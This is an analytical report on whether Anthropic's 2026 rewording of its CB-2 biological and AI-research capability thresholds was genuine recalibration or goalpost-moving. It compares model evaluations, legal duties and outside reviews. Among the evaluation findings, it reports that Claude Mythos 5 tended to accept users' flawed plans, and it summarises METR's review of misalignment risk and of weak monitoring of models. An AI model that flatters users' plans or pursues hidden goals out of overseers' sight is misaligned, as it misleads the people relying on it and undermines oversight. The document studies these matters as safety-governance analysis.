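Anthropic described the change in two ways. In the policy's change log, it wrote that the update "revises" the threshold to track the danger better. Two days later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, it called the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". It printed the old and new thresholds side by side and argued that its earlier reasons for placing models below the old one would also place them below the new one.

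The April judgement on Claude Mythos Preview gives this account some support. Anthropic cleared that model under the old wording because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing between hypotheses, which are skills a team might look for in a leading specialist. It did so even though it was unsure how much the model could speed up the work of people who already had the expertise to develop weapons. So at least a month before it changed the wording, Anthropic was already more concerned about models replacing experts than about models helping them.

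However, the old arguments would still work if the new threshold were higher, so their still working does not show that the two thresholds are equivalent. If a fairground raises the minimum height for a ride from 1.2 to 1.4 metres, every child who was too short before is still too short. To show that it had only clarified the threshold, Anthropic would need to establish that any model below the new threshold would also have been below the old one.

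Critics mainly objected to calling the change a clarification when it raised the bar. Some also doubted the theory behind the change. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considered the replacement of scarce experts a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that one. A state programme might succeed with several competent virologists and no world-leading one. A model could make such a programme more dangerous by speeding up the virologists' work or catching their mistakes, even if it couldn't replace a rare specialist.

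This objection is persuasive because the new wording depends on the assumption that scarce expertise is the main barrier. If the main barrier is instead the amount of work, or the number of things that can go wrong, a model could remove much of that barrier and stay below CB-2.

The dispute made little difference to Opus 4.8, because Anthropic considered it no stronger in biology than Mythos Preview, which the company had cleared under the old wording. But Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview at predicting how well a set of RNA sequences would work. Anthropic discounted this result because Opus 4.8 did worse on a measure that covered only the top 5 per cent of sequences. That focus was sensible, since researchers would develop only the best candidates, but Anthropic had not reported the measure in earlier system cards, and a measure is easier to trust if it is chosen before the results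 are known.

### Would Mythos 5 have reached the old threshold?

The wording became important on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners and Claude Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, to the public. Anthropic judged the model to be close to CB-2 but below it, and called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

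The strongest evidence that the model had reached CB-2 came from an exercise with a beneficial purpose. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, including two world-leading experts, and the other three were general microbiologists. All six pairs used Mythos 5.

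Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic took the result as a sign that the model could let generalists do the work of leading specialists on at least some tasks.

Six pairs are too few to establish this. If the pairs had been ranked at random, generalists would have taken the first two places one time in five. The exercise also had no group working without the model, so the estimate of time saved depends on the graders' opinion. Protecting a crop may also require different skills from developing a weapon.

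Other tests gave Anthropic reasons to classify the model as below the threshold. In one, five teams of three used Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Expert testers found that the model rarely produced ideas they considered new. It also tended to accept users' plans even after identifying flaws in them, and recovered poorly when someone pointed out its errors.

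Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace most kinds of world-class expertise, but could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success". These findings support placing the model below the new threshold, but they are poor grounds for placing it below the old one, which required only significant help and gave a team with expert support as its example.

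In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) stated that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet provide uplift to well-resourced groups trying to make novel weapons. By June, Anthropic could no longer make that argument, which would keep a model below either threshold because a model that gives experts no help cannot replace them.

| Model | CB-2 wording in force | Could it help people who already had resources or expertise? | Anthropic's judgement |
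|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Old | Not yet | Below |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Old | Uncertain how much it might speed them up | Below |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | New | As for Mythos Preview | Below |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | New | Probably, and it could materially raise their chances | Below, but near the border |

There are still three ways in which Mythos 5 might have fallen short of the old threshold:

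- **Harm:** The old wording covered only weapons far more damaging than COVID-19, and Anthropic did not specify whether the model could help with weapons on that scale.
- **Resources:** Anthropic was describing well-resourced teams, while the old example was a moderately resourced one, which might be less able to use the model's help.
- **Amount of help:** The old wording did not define "significantly". If a team's chance of success rose from 1 to 2 per cent, some people would call that significant and others would not.

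Mythos 5 therefore probably gave enough help to meet the old wording, but it is unclear whether it met the requirement on harm. Anthropic would at least have found it very hard to rule out that the model had reached the old threshold. A strict rule-out requirement, like the one in force when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, would have led to a precautionary finding.

Anthropic could have settled much of this by assessing Mythos 5 against both wordings. It made a brief comparison of this kind in the same system card, in a footnote on its threshold for sabotage by AI systems. It said there that the threshold differed from an earlier one in the policy and that several past models would probably meet it. A similar footnote on CB-2 would have shown readers whether the new wording had changed the result.

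The omission is more noticeable because Anthropic changed the threshold only two weeks before releasing Mythos 5. It had probably begun testing the model by then, since the tests included long exercises with outside experts. Anthropic may have learned from early results that the old wording no longer described its main concern, that the next model was about to reach the threshold, or both. The published documents do not show which mattered more.

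The new wording is still ambiguous. A team needs to replace only one leading specialist to meet the threshold, and Anthropic wrote that replacing world-class experts "may now be possible in a few areas". That would be enough only if those areas include expertise that a weapons team needs and would otherwise lack.

### The judgement on Mythos 5.1

Anthropic was more confident about the next model in the series, Claude Mythos 5.1. On 1 September, it determined that the model was below CB-2, with "some uncertainty", although the model was modestly more capable than both Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5. In July, Anthropic had treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

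In a repeat of the rice exercise, two specialist teams scored slightly higher overall than three generalist teams. But the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. With so few teams, the change from June's result could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic also gave two new reasons for judging the model to be below the threshold. Mythos 5.1 sometimes misreported the findings of real studies in ways that only someone who knew the field would notice, though it almost never invented references. Its laboratory plans also ignored practical limits such as available space and staff. Both weaknesses would matter to a team relying on the model in place of an expert.

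However, the experts had tested an earlier version of the model with its safeguards removed, and Anthropic suspected that these weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version. A team using the final model might therefore get better help than the experts did. Anthropic acknowledged that this modestly reduced its confidence.

Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have reached CB-2, but thought the evidence was thin. The judgement depended heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had rated the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspected that one automated test had understated the model's ability, because the people the model was compared with had more resources.

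They were most concerned that Anthropic had not asked anyone outside the company to assess whether the model had reached the threshold. Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation, had worked with Anthropic on the rice exercise, and independent experts had graded it, but Anthropic still decided how much weight to give the results. In a case this close, a second opinion from people who had seen the unpublished evidence would have been valuable.

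### What would crossing have changed?

A CB-2 finding would probably have changed little about how Anthropic released Mythos 5. Even without one, the company put in place much of the wider protection it promises at CB-2. It added classifiers to Fable 5 that restricted access to advanced biological research, and it planned a separate programme for vetted scientists.

These restrictions went far beyond questions about weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch because skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. When a classifier blocked a question in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi describes the range of affected questions as sometimes comically broad.

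This is the best evidence that Anthropic did not reword CB-2 to avoid restricting its model, since a company trying to escape the burden of a threshold would be unlikely to accept so much of it voluntarily. It also fits a prediction in thezvi's review of the risk report that a leading developer would act on an obviously risky model even if it fell just short of a threshold. The same review predicted that developers would change or work around a threshold if a model crossed it but seemed harmless.

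Security against theft was a weaker point. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 controls for Mythos 5 and conceded that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's unprotected biological abilities. A CB-2 finding might not have closed this gap, because Anthropic's most demanding security standard had been only a recommendation to the industry since February, but it would have made the gap harder for governments to overlook.

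The finding would also have made the model's extra restrictions obligatory instead of voluntary. Anthropic can relax the extra restrictions on a model below CB-2 whenever it thinks they are no longer worthwhile. If it had found that the model was above CB-2, it would first have had to explain why weaker protections still met its promise, or change the policy again.

Anthropic has in effect created an unwritten level between CB-1 and CB-2. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 have the extra biological safeguards, while Opus 5, which Anthropic considers weaker, does not. The company has not published a rule for deciding which future models will need these safeguards. It could adapt the old CB-2 wording, lowering the level of harm to match the new version. Under that rule, a model that could significantly help an expert team would get the extra safeguards, and one that could replace a leading specialist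 would reach CB-2.

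## How can an observer tell recalibration from goalpost-moving?

Outsiders usually cannot find out why a company changed a threshold, but they can check how it made the change and whether the change exempted a particular model from a response it would otherwise have triggered. Six checks are useful, but for every major revision since 2024, at least one of them cannot be settled from public evidence.

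### What to check

A company that rewords a threshold before it knows how its next model performs cannot be fitting the wording to the result. To check this, an observer would need to know when staff first saw the test results, which may be weeks before a release. Companies rarely publish that date, so outsiders have to use the release date as a rough substitute. Evidence of early drafts can also help. For example, Drake Thomas recalls early discussion of something like version 3.0 that took place at least 13 months before the final text.

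A company's stated reason for changing a threshold matters because the threshold is meant to track a danger. If the company argues that the old wording tracked the danger badly, other people can examine the threat model and disagree. An argument about the burden of compliance may be sound, but it would apply equally to a well-placed threshold. Anthropic gave both kinds of reason in October 2024. It relaxed its autonomy threshold for a reason that concerned the danger. It also dropped its fixed tests, partly because its best tests changed so often that, as it wrote in its change log, dropping them was "more practical" than having the board approve tests in advance. Anthropic was candid about this reason, but the change also removed a check on the staff who ran the tests.

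This check is fairly easy to pass, because companies know that reasons about danger sound better. Anthropic has accepted the principle behind the check in one part of its policy, where it promises to try not to weaken the goals in its safety roadmap "simply because we are unable to achieve them". It makes no similar promise about its capability thresholds.

An observer can learn more by checking which models would change status under the new wording. If every existing model stays on the same side of the threshold, the change has no immediate effect, whatever the motive. If the only model to change sides is the company's next release, the company has much more to explain. A change that passes this check can still matter later, because a company can raise a threshold well before any model comes near it.

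A company gains little from rewording a threshold if its safeguards stay in place, so outsiders should look at the safeguards it actually uses as well as those its policy requires. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months of contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models. Anthropic itself disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report. Someone who read only the policy would probably have assumed that the filters were on, though the episode is not evidence that Anthropic was loosening a threshold.

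Honest labelling makes the other checks possible. If a company calls a change a revision and shows the old text, readers can judge its effect. Anthropic keeps earlier versions of its policy online. In late May 2026, it also offered redlines, which mark added and deleted words, for the revisions of May 2025, April 2026 and May 2026. It listed none for October 2024 or for version 3.0 in February 2026. A redline of a complete rewrite would have been hard to read, but without one, readers had to find the dropped promises themselves or rely on other people's summaries.

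Somebody other than the people who want to release the model should have a say. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the directors. The trust can therefore object to a new threshold but cannot block it through this process. It has more power when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models already pose similar risks, because both the board and the trust must then approve the risk report.

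### The revisions compared

The table applies these checks to six revisions. "Unclear" marks questions that public evidence cannot settle.

| Revision | Made before the next model's results? | Stated reason | Would any model change status? | Do the safeguards stay? | Labelled, with the old text? | Independent review of the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Unclear; an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed a week later | Danger and workload | None known | Not for autonomy, which now led only to more testing and preparation | Changes listed, no redline | None published |
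| OpenAI, April 2025 | Probably not; o3 followed a day later | Danger, and whether it can be measured | Low and Medium ratings disappeared; no model known to have dropped from High | Mostly, but persuasion left the framework | Called an update, with reasons | None published |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Probably not; Claude Opus 4 followed eight days later | Danger | No, but unclear whether Anthropic's security met the old standard | Partly; the standard covered fewer insiders | Called minor, with a redline | None published |
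| Anthropic, February 2026 | Not for Claude Opus 4.6; unclear for later models | Danger, feasibility and competition | Unclear for Claude Opus 4.6 on AI research | ASL-3 yes, the implied pause no | Called a rewrite, no redline | None published beforehand |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Probably not; Claude Mythos 5 followed two weeks later | Danger | Possibly Claude Mythos 5 | Yes, and wider, but partly by choice | Called both a revision and a clarification, with both texts | None published |
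| Anthropic, July 2026 | Unclear | Danger, and the difficulty of defining it | Unclear | Yes | Called a revision, with reasons | None of the wording; METR assessed the models |

The number of checks a change passes is a poor guide, because some checks matter far more than others. The May 2026 change to CB-2 was among the best documented, since Anthropic published both wordings, but it is also the change that most plausibly kept a model from meeting a threshold. The documentation let critics notice this problem but did not resolve it.

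The May 2025 change is the hardest to judge, because public evidence does not show whether Anthropic's security already met the old standard.

Version 3.0 fits neither category neatly. Anthropic changed the consequences of reaching the higher thresholds, dropping the implied pause. It argued that pausing alone would not make the world safer, not that the thresholds measured danger badly. The change therefore had the effect of goalpost-moving, though Anthropic made it openly and largely in advance.

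Observers don't know what Anthropic knew about its unreleased models when it reworded its threshold for automated AI research in July 2026. The company's August report covers one of them, called Model 2. According to thezvi, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had Model 2 by 15 July, a week after the rewording. If staff had already seen that score when they changed the definition, they did so while a new model was getting closer to meeting it.

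### Why suspicious timing fits both explanations

Faults in a definition often stay hidden until a model comes close to meeting it. While AI tools contributed little to research, nobody at Anthropic had to decide whether to count steady progress as acceleration if progress would have slowed without the tools. Once the tools contributed a lot, the question became urgent. The timing of a revision therefore does little to show whether a company is honestly correcting a fault or looking for an excuse, since both would happen at about the same time.

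Suppose 60 per cent of honest corrections and 90 per cent of self-serving changes are made when a model is near the threshold. Such timing is then only 1.5 times as likely for a self-serving change as for an honest correction. An observer who began with even odds should raise the probability of goalpost-moving from 50 to 60 per cent, which is hardly enough to justify an accusation.

Frequent releases weaken the evidence further. If a company releases a model every eight weeks, a revision made on a random day has a one in four chance of falling in the two weeks before a release. With six such revisions, the chance that at least one falls in that period is 1 − 0.75⁶, or about 82 per cent. A critic who searches the record for a badly timed change will therefore usually find one.

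A company can make the timing of a threshold change less suspicious. It could publish a fault in the threshold as soon as staff find it, even if the new wording isn't ready. It could also keep the old wording in force for any model already in testing and apply the new wording only to later models. Staff could then correct the threshold, but the correction wouldn't make it easier to release the model they are testing.

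thezvi argues for something close to this. Companies should be able to loosen a rule when they have good evidence, because a company that can never loosen its rules will never write strict ones. But the bar for changing a rule "in response to a pending event" should be much higher than it is now, and companies should accept some real costs from rules they have come to think are foolish. Otherwise the promise to act at a threshold, agreed in advance, has no force on the one occasion when it matters.

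Keeping a faulty threshold for another release would be dangerous if the threshold is too lenient. A company could avoid this by flagging any model that meets either the old or the new wording during the transition. That would have suited CB-2, since the new version was stricter about the model's ability and looser about the harm. It would also have added little burden for Anthropic with Claude Mythos 5, because the company adopted most of the extra biological safeguards anyway.

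### The 2009 dispute over the word "pandemic"

The World Health Organization (WHO) once faced a similar accusation, except that its critics thought it had lowered a threshold. One of its web pages had described a flu pandemic as causing enormous numbers of deaths and illness. In early May 2009, as a new strain of swine flu spread, the WHO removed that description after a journalist asked about it. On 11 June it declared a pandemic, which activated some governments' advance vaccine contracts. The outbreak proved milder than many had feared, and critics alleged that the WHO had changed its definition to make the declaration possible.

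A committee of outside experts, chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg, reviewed the WHO's response and reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of malfeasance. The timing of the deletion looked terrible, but the phrase about deaths had appeared only in descriptive material and had never determined whether an outbreak counted as a pandemic. The WHO's formal definition depended on how far a virus had spread, and the organization had begun revising its formal guidance in 2007, long before the new strain appeared.

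The committee still faulted the WHO for altering its web pages without notice or explanation, which had invited suspicion of a secret change. The WHO had made things worse by being reluctant to admit its part in the confusion. The committee also found that the WHO needed a better way to describe a pandemic's severity, so the critics had identified a real weakness even though their main accusation was wrong.

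An AI company in the same position would need records showing when it began to revise a threshold, and an independent body with access to them. Fineberg's committee could interview officials and read internal documents, but it did not report until almost two years after the declaration. No comparable body has investigated a change to an AI capability threshold. The comparison also favours the WHO because the WHO deleted a loose description, whereas Anthropic changed the CB-2 wording it used to classify its models.

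### Publishing the old and new measures together

Statistical agencies regularly change how they measure things that governments would like to look better, such as unemployment. They can protect themselves from suspicion by running the old and new methods side by side for a while. Before introducing a new unemployment questionnaire in January 1994, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics tested it for 18 months on a separate sample of about 12,000 households while continuing the old survey.

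The new questionnaire initially appeared to raise the unemployment rate by about half a percentage point. In early 1994 the agency gave the old questionnaire to the separate sample to find out how much of the gap came from the households rather than the questions. Later analysis attributed much less of the gap to the new questionnaire. Economists could find the error in the first comparison because the agency had published both sets of figures.

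The agency also publishes a research series that applies its later methods for measuring inflation to prices as far back as 1978, so that users can separate a real change in inflation from a change in method.

After revising a threshold, AI developers could assess at least the next model they release against both the old and new wording. They could also apply the new wording to earlier models to see whether any they had flagged would no longer be flagged. Anthropic did part of this for Claude Opus 4.8 but not for Claude Mythos 5, where the two versions of CB-2 were more likely to lead to different conclusions.

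Two versions of a threshold are harder to compare than unemployment rates because applying them takes judgement. The staff who preferred the new version would also be interpreting the old one. A developer could instead give the same evidence to two groups of outside experts, one using the old version and the other the new. If the groups disagreed about a model, readers would at least know that the change of wording mattered.

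### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, took effect in January 2026. Under section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code, a developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not have to publish a comparison with the old text, obtain anyone's approval, or show that the change leaves the public as safe as before.

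A 30-day limit is long compared with the pace of releases. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 just 14 days after it changed CB-2. At that pace, a developer could reword a threshold, release a model under the new wording, and publish its reasons more than two weeks after the release without missing the deadline. Anthropic's policy is stricter, because the company promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect and to record what changed.

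The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further for the companies that sign it. When they update their framework, they must include a changelog that explains how and why, with a version number and date. They must also give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to the updated framework within five business days. An official could therefore see a change before the public does, and the public may receive only a summary.

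#### Voluntary policies and compliance documents

These duties apply to the document a company uses to comply with the law, which may not be the policy outsiders have been reading. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy says that the company handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI also has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under the California law and as the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU code. OpenAI promises to publish a changelog, with justifications, within 30 days of a material update and to present such updates to a committee of its foundation's board.

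If a company changed only its voluntary policy, SB 53 would probably not require it to justify the change. Anthropic published reasons for its revisions of February, May and July 2026, but it may have had no legal duty to do so.

The separation matters less when the two documents contain the same thresholds. OpenAI's governance framework repeats the main biological and cybersecurity definitions from its Preparedness Framework almost word for word, but calls the levels Tier 2 and Tier 3 instead of High and Critical. It also mentions OpenAI's practice of treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company cannot rule that out. If OpenAI loosened a definition only in the Preparedness Framework, the stricter wording would remain in the legal document, and loosening it there too would trigger the duty to explain.

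The responses promised in the two documents can still differ. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, while the governance framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released and applies to internal use only in some cases. OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how it decides on releases. A court might have to decide how much of the voluntary Preparedness Framework these statements make binding.

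Nathan Calvin of Encode made a stronger complaint about Anthropic, describing its compliance framework as a weaker alternative to the Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the reply by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defended both the framework and the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is reasonable in a new field, but a company that puts its firmest promises in a voluntary document rather than the legal one can still withdraw the promises that matter most.

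One part of the California law probably does apply to voluntary policies. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, and this rule is not limited to the compliance framework. A company that knowingly described a higher threshold as a mere clarification could be at risk of violating it. However, the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, and the disagreement over CB-2 shows how broad that exemption is.

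### What outside review has added

Anthropic's external reviews cover its risk reports but not changes to the policy itself. The company has let METR review several sections, which is more than its policy requires, and METR's findings show what an informed outsider can and cannot establish.

The earliest of these reviews, METR (2026), caught errors that ordinary readers might have missed. It examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's risk report from February, the month the company dropped its entry-level researcher threshold. Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the survey was too small to reveal much about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could do all of it.

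METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but relied partly on evidence that appeared after the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original report alone. Anthropic was expected to revise the public report in response. A company can therefore reach a defensible conclusion about a threshold with inadequate evidence, and readers who check only whether the conclusion was right would not notice that the evidence was inadequate.

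*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's October assessment of the danger that Anthropic's models might pursue harmful goals of their own. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

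The October review was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review is also of little use for judging the disputed revisions, because it concerned the sabotage threshold, whose definition had not changed since February.

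METR had much more access for its November work on automated AI research, but could publish less of what it saw. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

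METR thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July, even as reworded that month. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further and judged from the public assessment that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. According to Cotra, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued.

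The July test requires a baseline spanning at least three generations of models, so a doubling from one year to the next does not quite match it. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic itself determined that it had met the threshold, but public evidence does not show whether the review influenced that decision.

Outsiders still have to trust METR on the most important step, attributing the faster progress to AI, because its reasons are among the redacted material. Other researchers can weigh METR's reputation and conclusions but cannot repeat the analysis. Relying on METR is better than relying on Anthropic alone, since the policy bars reviewers from having a financial interest in the company. But outsiders can check far less than they can with the statistical agencies, which publish the figures themselves.

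None of these reviews considered whether Anthropic was right to change a threshold. The company could get such a review under its existing rules. Since April 2026 its trust has had the power to request an external review of any section of a risk report, and the August report includes a section on the changes to the CB-2 and AI research thresholds. The trust could ask reviewers to judge the latest models against the old and new wordings, using the unredacted evidence. When thezvi read that report in August, the trust had not asked for any review of it.
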